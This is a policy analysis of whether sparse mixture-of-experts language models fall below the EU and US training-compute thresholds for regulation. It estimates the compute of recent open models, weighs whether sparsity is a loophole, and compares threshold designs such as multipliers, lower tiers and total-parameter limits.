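| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 / 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,040 / 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 / 5.1 | Not disclosed | 1.5 to 4.5 × 10^24 | 15% to 45% |
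| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 / 41 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1,040 / 32 | 30.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 / 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 / 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% (within 30% of the threshold) |

The total for Kimi K2.5 includes the 15.5 trillion tokens that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports, again on the assumption that Moonshot started from K2's weights. Epoch AI also estimates 5.2 × 10^25 for Behemoth, but calls the figure preliminary because Meta was still training the model.

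OpenAI did not disclose how many tokens it trained gpt-oss-120b on, but it did say that training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The range in the table assumes that the chips ran at 20% to 60% of their 16-bit peak speed. The upper end looks too high for a model this sparse, since 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP would mean training on almost 150 trillion tokens.

Mistral Large 3 would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 41 trillion tokens. No model in the table used that many tokens, so Mistral Large 3 is probably below the threshold, though by an unknown margin.

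Apart from V4-Pro, the six models below the threshold with known token counts would need 1.7 to 4.5 times as much compute to reach it. Errors in the simple formula are too small to close gaps of that size, although a very large reinforcement learning programme could close the smallest. Every model in the table with an estimate is also below 10^26, and Behemoth is the closest at about half that figure.

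### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the last 3%

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion pre-training tokens for the Pro model, which comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% below the 10^25 threshold. Even the largest values that round to those two figures give a total just under 10^25.

The omissions from the formula probably account for it. V4 keeps V3's extra prediction module, and if the module again adds about 4%, V4-Pro comes to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. Attention adds more, though perhaps a smaller share than in V3, because V4 compresses earlier tokens before comparing them.

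Post-training compute also counts toward the legal total, but DeepSeek's method may exclude much of it. The company first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists on answers that this model wrote itself. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the training of distillation teachers, so if the specialists count as teachers, most of the reinforcement learning compute is excluded from V4-Pro's total.

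Training the student itself, at 8 operations per active parameter per token, would use up the remaining 3% after roughly 760 billion tokens.

V4-Pro's training compute is therefore more likely than not to be slightly above 10^25 on a full count. DeepSeek could still report 9.7 × 10^24 and stay within the Commission's 30% margin of error, as long as that was its best estimate. DeepSeek's model documentation (2026) lists the total and active parameters but not the number of training tokens or the training compute, so an outsider has to find the token count in the technical report.

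DeepSeek has since updated V4 Pro, and Willison (2026) mentions a version labelled 0813. Any further training adds to the same compute total.

### The strongest open models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ranks open models by a general capability score called the Progress Index. Its *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists the models' sizes but not how many tokens they were trained on. The next table therefore shows how many tokens each model would need to reach 10^25, and what its compute would be if its developer had used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro.

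| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Progress Index | Tokens needed for 10^25 (trillions) | Compute at 33 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 / 104 | 341 | 16 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 / 50.2 | 327 | 33 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 / 16 | 324 | 104 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 / 40 | 323 | 42 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 / 25 | 322 | 67 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
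| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,000 / 42 | 321 | 40 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 / 6 | 320 | 278 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 / 18 | 319 | 93 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2,400 / 95 | 318 | 18 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Step 5 Preview | 600 / 27 | 318 | 62 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428 / 23 | 318 | 72 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

On this assumption, nine of the eleven models are below the European threshold. Three of the nine (Hy4, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro) are within 30% of it, so a somewhat larger token count would put them above it.

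The assumption may be too low for some developers, who may have used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. If each model's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pre-training, five models would still be below 10^25 FLOP: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Ling 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. Ling 3.1 Flash would be only about 1% below.

The models are much further from the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the most active parameters in the table, would have to be trained on 160 trillion tokens to reach it.

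The scores have little to do with the number of active parameters. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores two points higher than Qwen3.8 2.4T, although the larger model does about sixteen times as much arithmetic per token. The two may differ in age and post-training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. But a regulator who sorted Alibaba's two models by compute would probably place only the lower-scoring one in the higher category.

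*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar case from November 2026, an open model with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. The model ranks first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks compared with four other open models from around the same time, including GLM-5.2. It would need about 72 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Its pre-training text includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, but the developers have published their training data, so the European exemption for public synthetic data should apply.

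### Capability on either side of the European threshold

As early as 2024, sparse models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP outperformed some dense models trained with more. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which used roughly ten times as much training compute, scored 51.1%. Both scored about 88.5% on MMLU, a broad exam.

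The comparison with Llama favours the newer model, which had better data and methods as well as experts. Comparing models with the best closed ones of the same period is harder on the sparse models, and they still come fairly close. These scores are from the Intelligence Index, another combined measure by Artificial Analysis:

| Model | April 2026 | July 2026 | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
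| GPT-5.5 | 60 | | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | | Not disclosed |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | | Probably below 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | | About 10^25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 59.9 | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 58.9 | Not disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | | 57.1 | Probably above 10^25, below 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 55.7 | Not disclosed |
| GLM-5.2 | | 51.1 | Probably below 10^25 |

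The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and the July scores from codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The index changes over time, so scores from different months aren't comparable. The K2.6 entry assumes that Moonshot built the model on K2.5 at the same size. If so, it would take about 22 trillion more tokens to cross the threshold. The GLM-5.2 entry assumes 40 billion active parameters, the same number as in its successor, which has the same total size.

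DeepSeek puts V4-Pro's reasoning about three to six months behind the best closed models. V4-Flash used about a quarter of V4-Pro's compute, and DeepSeek reports that it matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning when it can give longer answers. It does worse than V4-Pro on factual knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks.

GLM-5.2 is below the threshold, and how far it trails closed models depends on the task. In the benchmark table from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), it scores 91.2 on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 at 91.0. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scores 46.2, while Opus 4.8 scores 59.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 73.0.

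Kimi K3 matters more for the American threshold than for the European one. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on only the 15.5 trillion tokens it used for K2, its training compute would be 3% below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Twice as many tokens would put it at 1.9 × 10^25. In July, K3 was within three points of the best closed model on the Intelligence Index. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also describes it as very near the frontier at release, and second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office-type work. California and New York would not treat K3 as a frontier model unless its training took several times as much compute as its size suggests.

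The closed models have since moved ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's capabilities index in September, four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can be near the frontier at release and clearly behind it a few months later, so any statement about "frontier" models below a threshold soon goes out of date.

A small model can also score highly while staying below 10^25, even if it isn't sparse. In August 2026, Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. Even if all of its 27 billion parameters process every token, as in a dense model, it would need to train on 62 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Better data, post-training and learning from larger models presumably explain much of this result, and they must also explain part of the sparse models' scores.

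### Sparse models above the threshold

Sparsity doesn't keep a model below 10^25 if the developer uses enough active parameters and training text. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, more than two-thirds of Llama 3.1 405B's total, and its estimated compute is higher. Cursor's Composer 2 is also above the threshold.

Google describes Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers. Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.5 Pro took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, but places both above 10^25 FLOP because of their performance and the computing power available to Google.

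These estimates are weak evidence about how sparse models use compute. Google hasn't published the token counts, so Epoch estimated Gemini 1.5 Pro's compute from its benchmark scores, using the usual relationship between the two. This method overestimates the compute of a sparse model that scores unusually well for the compute it used.

To check the method, Epoch left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from its scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error among the models it lists was for DeepSeek-V2, the sparse predecessor of V3. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. If the method overestimated Gemini 1.5 Pro by the same factor, the true figure would be about 3.5 × 10^24, well below the threshold. One example doesn't show that the method always overestimates sparse models, and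 Google has ample hardware for larger runs. Still, nobody outside Google can say with confidence how far Gemini models exceed 10^25, or whether 1.5 Pro exceeds it at all.

### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and stops in mid-2025. Only nine have what Epoch calls a high-precision estimate. Eight have no numerical estimate, and Epoch includes them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch found another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might be above it. Epoch counts each training run once, so fine-tuned versions don't get separate entries.

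Two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Grok-3's estimate is 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch has since put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest known training run.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow. They projected the total compute available for AI, growing at a median of about 4.1 times a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they saw from 2017 to 2023.

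| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning's starting count, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Forecast for the end of 2028, median | 165 | 81 |
| Forecast for the end of 2028, 90% range | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

Going from 33 models in mid-2025 to 103 at the end of 2028 requires about 1.7 new models a month, and reaching the median of 165 requires just over three. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports about two a month during 2024. At that constant rate the total would be about 117, near the bottom of the forecast range. Kumar and Manning expect the rate to rise, and Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models would soon cross the threshold also suggests an increase. Judging whether the forecast is on track would require a count from late 2026.

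Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. If the middle figure is roughly right, nearly all of those models are closed, because even the largest open sparse models would have to train on implausible amounts of text to exceed the threshold.

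Both forecasts extrapolate spending and compute rather than capability. They assume in effect that developers who save operations through sparsity will use the savings for larger training runs. A company that used sparsity to cut costs while keeping its models' capabilities the same would not add to the count.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. In their median forecast, this would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 would have to be trained on 80 trillion tokens to reach it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 170 trillion, so a rule designed to keep the number of covered models manageable would probably exclude both. The largest training run also doesn't necessarily produce the most capable model. Transformer's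 *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

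## Whether sparsity is a loophole

People who call sparsity a loophole in compute thresholds may mean any of three things:

- a sparse model can be highly capable even though its training compute is below a threshold;
- legislators meant the threshold to cover such models, and it doesn't;
- developers choose sparse designs in order to stay below the threshold.

There is good evidence that some capable sparse models fall below the thresholds. Whether legislators meant to cover them depends on the law. Nothing published so far shows that a developer chose sparsity to avoid regulation.

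### Capable models below a threshold

Several sparse models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP have trailed the best closed models by only months. But dense models can also perform much better than expected for their compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) gives the example of Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM, also a dense model, with only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better fine-tuning and learning from larger models.

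Sparsity lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of perhaps 2 to 7. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a factor of 2 to 7 equals nine months to about two years of ordinary progress, and sparsity is itself part of that progress. It makes a fixed threshold less effective in the same way that other training improvements do, and it does not do so exceptionally fast.

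### What legislators meant to cover

The EU AI Act defines its systemic-risk class by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler interpret this as a moving target, reasoning that legislators would have specified a date if they had meant the leading models at a fixed time. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission similarly says the threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models" and expects the set of such models to change.

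On that interpretation, a sparse model that only matches the best models of 2023 is outside the group that legislators had in mind. The clearest example of a frontier model that the threshold failed to catch is DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. It had used about half of the threshold compute, and a Commission spokesperson credited DeepSeek with frontier capabilities. Most of the sparse models below 10^25 FLOP in 2026 trail the best closed models, so they probably don't meet the legal definition either. If one did, the Commission could designate it, but the provider would not have to notify the Commission. The main gap in the European law is therefore that the Commission may lack information about such a model.

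The American threshold of 10^26 operations had a different purpose. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator choosing it in 2024 should have believed that no existing model had worrying capabilities and that only more capable models needed attention. Sparse models have since surpassed the capabilities of those 2024 models with far less compute. GPT-4o, one of the leading models of mid-2024, scored 48% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. GLM-5.2 scored 91% in 2026, and its training compute was probably below even the European threshold.

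The American threshold therefore misses models that it was originally meant to cover. This gap is harder to call a loophole in California's law, because the legislature adopted the figure in 2025, after DeepSeek's releases, and acknowledged that smaller companies' models might need further legislation. Legislators appear to have knowingly accepted the limit.

### Why developers choose sparsity

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that a compute threshold gives AI developers one more reason to economise on compute. Compute is a cost, so they already want to use less of it for the same result. Ball contrasts compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks according to their capital. Banks generally want to grow, so they cross such a threshold in the normal course of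 business.

The saving from sparsity is large enough to explain why developers choose it, even without regulatory thresholds. Renting the chips to train DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million at the price DeepSeek assumed. If sparsity reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 7, a dense model with the same loss would have cost $11 million to $39 million. A sparse model also costs less to run each time it produces an answer. Ball adds that Chinese developers have had another reason to economise on compute, because American export controls limit their supply of chips.

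The order of events also counts against a regulatory motive. Google's researchers were putting mixture-of-experts layers into transformers by 2020, and the first compute threshold came in October 2023. Ball's later essay in Hyperdimensional, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, describes GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI did not publish the design, but if Ball is right, it released a sparse model seven months before any threshold existed. Google and Meta have since trained sparse models that probably took well over 10^25 FLOP, which suggests they were not using sparsity to stay below that level.

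A regulatory motive might still influence the size of a particular training run. Economists who suspect that firms are avoiding a legal threshold look for bunching, an unusual number of firms just below the threshold and few just above it. Among the sparse models with published figures, most of those below 10^25 FLOP used between a fifth and three-fifths of that amount. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close, at 97% by the simple formula, and a full count would probably put it slightly over. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens and the much smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion, so it doesn't appear to have chosen the amount of text to fit the threshold. Ten or so models are too few for a proper test, and a larger set with reliable counts could lead to a different conclusion.

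Developers know about the rule. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of sparse models, follows the Commission's annex to estimate 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest, and concludes that the stricter European duties don't apply. But that estimate is less than a twentieth of the threshold, so the developer didn't need to choose a sparse architecture to stay below it.

Van der Geest (2025) warns in the Tech Policy Press article *Bigger Might Not Be Better* that developers "may deliberately optimize" their models to stay below compute thresholds. This is a reasonable prediction, but the article gives no example. The incentive should be strongest for a company whose models are all near the threshold and which has never had to comply. A company that already has a model above the threshold has testing staff and procedures in place, so keeping its next model below would save it much less.

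### The argument over fixed thresholds

Ball's main objection to thresholds applies whatever anyone's motives are. As methods improve and chips get cheaper, a law with a fixed threshold gradually covers much of the industry. If the regulator instead raises the threshold to keep up with the frontier, only the largest companies have duties, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Ball considers thresholds adequate for a temporary purpose, such as getting the few leading companies to talk to the government. For anything lasting, he prefers existing law, voluntary technical standards and shared practices for testing models.

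Hooker's criticism is more technical. She argues that a new architecture can make an existing threshold irrelevant by changing the relationship between compute and performance, as transformers did in language modelling. She also objects that legislators chose 10^25 and 10^26 without justifying either number. Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led at the time, summarised her argument for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

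Hooker also criticizes the lack of any policy in 2024 that specified whether to count the compute for every expert in a mixture-of-experts model or only for those that run. She recommends counting all of it, because the model's performance depends on all its experts. The usual formula already does this if she means the operations that actually trained each expert. If she instead means counting every expert for every token, the result would in effect measure the model's size. The Commission's guidelines have since settled the question for the EU.

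Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' role as a first filter. They also expect better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk only gradually. Sparsity fits that expectation fairly well. It took years to spread, and the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. A 2- to 7-fold saving in compute equals six to seventeen months of that growth.

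Frontier companies have also tended to use the compute they save for larger runs. Suppose a developer with a budget of 4 × 10^25 FLOP switches from a dense design to a sparse one that needs a quarter of the compute for the same loss. If it keeps the same budget, its model will be equivalent to a dense one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and will still be above the European threshold. The model falls to the threshold only if the developer keeps capability constant and uses the whole saving to cut spending. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above both thresholds to grow faster each year, which would be unlikely if most companies cut their compute this way. The argument is weaker for companies that can't get enough chips to reach the threshold, including several of the Chinese developers with strong sparse models.

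Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as a way to detect dangerous abilities when they first appear. It argues that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a regulator should test those first. The alternative, testing every new model, would burden start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that obviously pose no such danger. The article sets aside the question of whether thresholds should later fall as smaller models gain the same abilities.

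The two sides are mostly arguing about different things here. A high threshold can work well for the first appearance of an ability but badly for its spread. If a leading closed model can help with a cyberattack, a regulator may learn this from the required tests some months before a sparse model below the threshold can do the same. Officials and companies can use that time to prepare defences. But once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them. For this reason, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for at least some duties.

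Defenders also point out that regulators can change the threshold. Bertuzzi described the delayed revision of the European threshold as an early test of whether the AI Act can keep up with the market. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a fixed interval for doing so. The AI Act requires updates "when necessary" rather than at fixed intervals, while California requires yearly recommendations.

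Van der Geest argues more broadly that harm depends on how people use a system. She cites a simple Dutch algorithm for detecting benefits fraud, which needed little computing power and led to unjust debts and family separations. Compute thresholds are not a sensible way to catch such systems, and Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. The example is a good argument for other laws, but it is irrelevant to how a threshold should treat sparse models.

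### Other reasons why compute understates capability

A 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind lists several methods that make a model more capable but that a simple count of operations misses or undervalues. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers have since put much more effort into other stages.

| Source of capability | Example | Counted in the EU? | Counted in California and New York? |
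|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Perhaps 2 to 7 times less compute for the same loss | Only the operations performed | Only the operations performed |
| Reasoning training | DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71% on a mathematics contest | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation | DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute | The student's training, but not the teacher's | The student's training, but not the teacher's |
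| Private synthetic data | About 25% of the pre-training budget for phi-4 | Yes | Unclear |
| Reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning | OpenAI researchers credited them for a mathematics olympiad gold medal | No | Not mentioned |
| Tools and supporting software | Claude Code gives a model access to files and programs | No | No |

The laws count reasoning training, but they weight each operation the same as in pre-training. Epoch AI and its co-authors estimate that spending the extra compute for OpenAI's o1 on more pre-training would hardly have changed its scores. They also report that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training comes to make up most of the total, the legal count will at least include most of the compute that matters, though one operation may still contribute far more to capability than another.

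These methods together probably matter more than sparsity. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and those estimates predate the first reasoning models. This factor and the saving from sparsity can't simply be multiplied, because researchers measured them on different tasks and know little about how they interact.

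For a law meant to identify the most advanced models, it also matters who uses a method. A method that every leading developer uses improves all their models and leaves their ranking by compute roughly intact. Heim and Koessler make this point about improvements after pre-training, and it increasingly applies to sparsity too. Distillation is different because it can produce a student model that is close to its teacher in capability but used far less compute. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick learned partly from Behemoth, and both models are sparse. Adding Behemoth's compute would move Maverick from about a fifth of the European threshold to more than five times it, a larger change than any plausible correction for sparsity would make.

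Sparsity is also the easiest of these problems to fix. Epoch AI and its co-authors note that if better pre-training were the only change, policymakers could handle it by periodically updating the threshold. They worry more that nobody understands how the newer stages combine. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also favour amending compute thresholds.

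### A separate threshold for sparse models

A legislator could keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP for dense models and set it at, say, 2.5 × 10^24 for sparse ones, assuming that sparsity reduces the compute needed fourfold. The lower threshold would cover DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

The operation count would stay the same, but the law would need to define sparsity. The obvious measure is the activation ratio, which a developer can calculate from the architecture, but a single cutoff would treat slightly and extremely sparse models alike. The law would cover sparse models that gained little from their experts, such as those trained on too little text, but not equally capable dense models such as Qwen 3.8 27B, if that model is dense. Newer designs would make sparsity harder to define. MASKerade switches off parts of a single network and stores no separate experts, so a definition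 based on experts might not apply to it.

Hooker raises a similar objection to separate thresholds for different kinds of model. Each threshold needs its own justification, and developers can adapt to the boundaries between them. Her example is the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which one model had already exceeded by a factor of six without appearing clearly riskier than earlier ones. A separate threshold for sparse models would also discourage a design solely for its efficiency, which saves money and energy.

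### A multiplier for dense-equivalent compute

A multiplier would avoid the sudden jump at a cutoff. The regulator would multiply a sparse model's operation count by the factor that sparsity saves, and compare the result with the ordinary threshold. One simple version is

adjusted compute = C · (total parameters / active parameters)^p

where C is the training compute and p is a number that the regulator chooses. A dense model has a ratio of 1, so its compute doesn't change.

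Most of the interesting cases would depend on the choice of p. The sparse model that Tian and colleagues tested has about 20.6 times as many total as active parameters, so a multiplier of 7 requires a p of about 0.64, and a multiplier of 2 requires about 0.23. Both values are within the range that the experiments support. DeepSeek-V3 comes to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with the higher value, which is well above the European threshold, and 7.5 × 10^24 with the lower one, which is below it.

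Such a formula would also give the largest multipliers to models with the most idle experts, even if those experts were useless. The 2017 model with 131,072 experts would have had a very large multiplier, although it generalised worse than smaller versions.

A regulator could instead ask each developer to measure how much compute sparsity saves by training pairs of small dense and sparse models. But the developer would choose the settings and would benefit from a low result. Outsiders could not check the figure without seeing a good deal of confidential work.

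This is a special case of effective compute, which adjusts a count of operations for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now and consider it more suitable for companies' internal safety policies. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's development to apply it, and publishing the results could reveal a company's technical progress to its competitors. A multiplier for sparsity alone would be simpler, but it would leave out the larger effects of distillation and reasoning training.

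### A threshold that moves or a lower one

Hooker proposes a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. The compute part would not require an estimate of how much compute sparsity saves, since nearly all the models in the comparison might be sparse. But the threshold would depend on which models the regulator included. Including thousands of small fine-tuned versions would lower it, and counting only notable models would raise it. Developers would also need to know the threshold before training, so the regulator would have to use the previous year's models. Hooker's threshold could also exclude efficient sparse models, as could the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning considered.

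The simplest fix is to lower the threshold for all models. This requires no definition of sparsity and no new measurement, and it also covers unusually efficient dense models. Dividing the European threshold by 7 gives about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cover every sparse model discussed above that has a published estimate, from Llama 4 Maverick upwards.

That threshold would produce many false alarms. A dense model with 16 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 15 trillion tokens. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the hardware time would cost about $1 million, which many start-ups could afford. They also point out that a threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve. If defences against misuse improve too, a given capability becomes less dangerous, and a regulator can leave the threshold higher.

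The false alarms would matter much less if the lower threshold triggered only a short report. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes tiered proposals, including a 2024 American one that would have required registration and benchmark results for lower-compute models and a permit for higher-compute ones. In the EU, providers of models trained with between 1.4 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP could report the operation count, the total and active parameters, any teacher model and a few standard test results. The full duties would still begin at 10^25 FLOP or on designation. The developer of a harmless 16-billion-parameter model would have to fill in a form, and the Commission would learn about models like DeepSeek-V3 without having to find them itself.

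## Thresholds based on total parameters

A law could impose extra duties on models above a certain number of total parameters, rather than a certain amount of training compute. Inactive experts would count in full, so a sparse model would be treated the same as a dense model with the same total. For dense models, a threshold of 300 billion parameters would roughly match the EU's compute threshold, because training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio researchers often recommend, takes about 10^25 FLOP.

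Ten of the eleven strong open models of late 2026 ranked by Artificial Analysis have more than 300 billion total parameters. Only two would have needed more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute if their developers had trained them all on 33 trillion tokens.

### Parameters in existing and proposed rules

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk. The first is "the number of parameters of the model", but the annex does not specify total or active parameters. The wording favours total parameters, since an idle expert's weights are still part of the model. However, the annex sets no parameter threshold and does not rank this criterion above the others, so the Commission can consider both total and active counts.

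Recital 98, which sets a benchmark of a billion parameters, is equally unspecific. In its questions and answers, the European Commission quotes the recital's opening words, which say that generality could "inter alia, also be determined by a number of parameters", so size is only one possible sign of generality. The Commission's guidelines turned the recital into a test based on compute, and the only other measure they name for possible future use is benchmark results.

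One EU document does specify total parameters. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can choose to sign, includes a model documentation form. In IBF Solutions' copy, *Model Documentation Form*, providers enter the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures and tick a size range, the highest of which is above a trillion. Qwen3-30B-A3B belongs in the range from 15 to 50 billion, although counting only its active parameters would put it two ranges lower. The form creates a record for regulators but attaches no duties to size.

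The 2023 US executive order required "at least tens of billions of parameters" without specifying whether this meant total or active parameters. The order also defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs" (Federal Register, 2023). An expert that is idle for one token helps determine the output for another, so this definition supports counting the parameters of all experts.

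A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would require companies to disclose information about their foundation models. It defines these as models that, among other things, generally have at least a billion parameters. A company would be covered if its model met any one of four further conditions:

- high performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk, for example to security or public health;
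- more than 10 million monthly users;
- more than 10 million monthly downloads;
- more than 10^26 training operations.

Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission could update the figures for users, downloads and operations, but not the billion-parameter figure.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.31*, from 2023, would have made companies register any generative model with "a capacity of at least one billion parameters". It defined a parameter as any variable or value used to control the model's operation or output. That clearly includes idle experts, and it might even include settings that a user can change, such as how random the answers are. (A disclaimer in the bill credits ChatGPT with helping to draft it.)

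Other American rules count operations instead, including the laws in California and New York and the Treasury's rules on investment in Chinese AI companies, which took effect in January 2025. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report in *Beyond FLOPs* that the Treasury's rules prohibit certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and require notification of others involving systems above 10^23.

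The choice between counting total and active parameters rarely matters for a threshold of one billion, because most current language models exceed it on either count. The choice matters far more at 300 billion, since even Llama 4 Behemoth, with about 2 trillion total parameters, has only 288 billion active ones. A law with a threshold that high would have to specify total parameters, or it might cover no sparse models.

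### Advantages of counting stored weights

A developer fixes the total parameter count when it designs the model, and ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't change it. A regulator would not have to decide, as it would when counting compute, whether to include discarded answers, the training of a teacher model or another company's earlier work. A parameter threshold also covers models that a company makes by merging existing ones with almost no training of its own, a case that a compute count handles badly.

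Anyone who downloads an open model can check its total parameter count by adding up the sizes of its matrices. Closed models are harder to check, but outsiders can make a rough estimate from how accurately a model answers factual questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does this by fitting a line between factual accuracy and the logarithm of size for 93 models of known size. It reports that, among sparse models, accuracy rises by 14.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in total parameters. At that rate, a closed model that scored five points higher than its size predicts would appear to be 2.2 times its real size. The method might expose a developer that reported a tenth of its model's real size, but it could not settle a dispute near a threshold.

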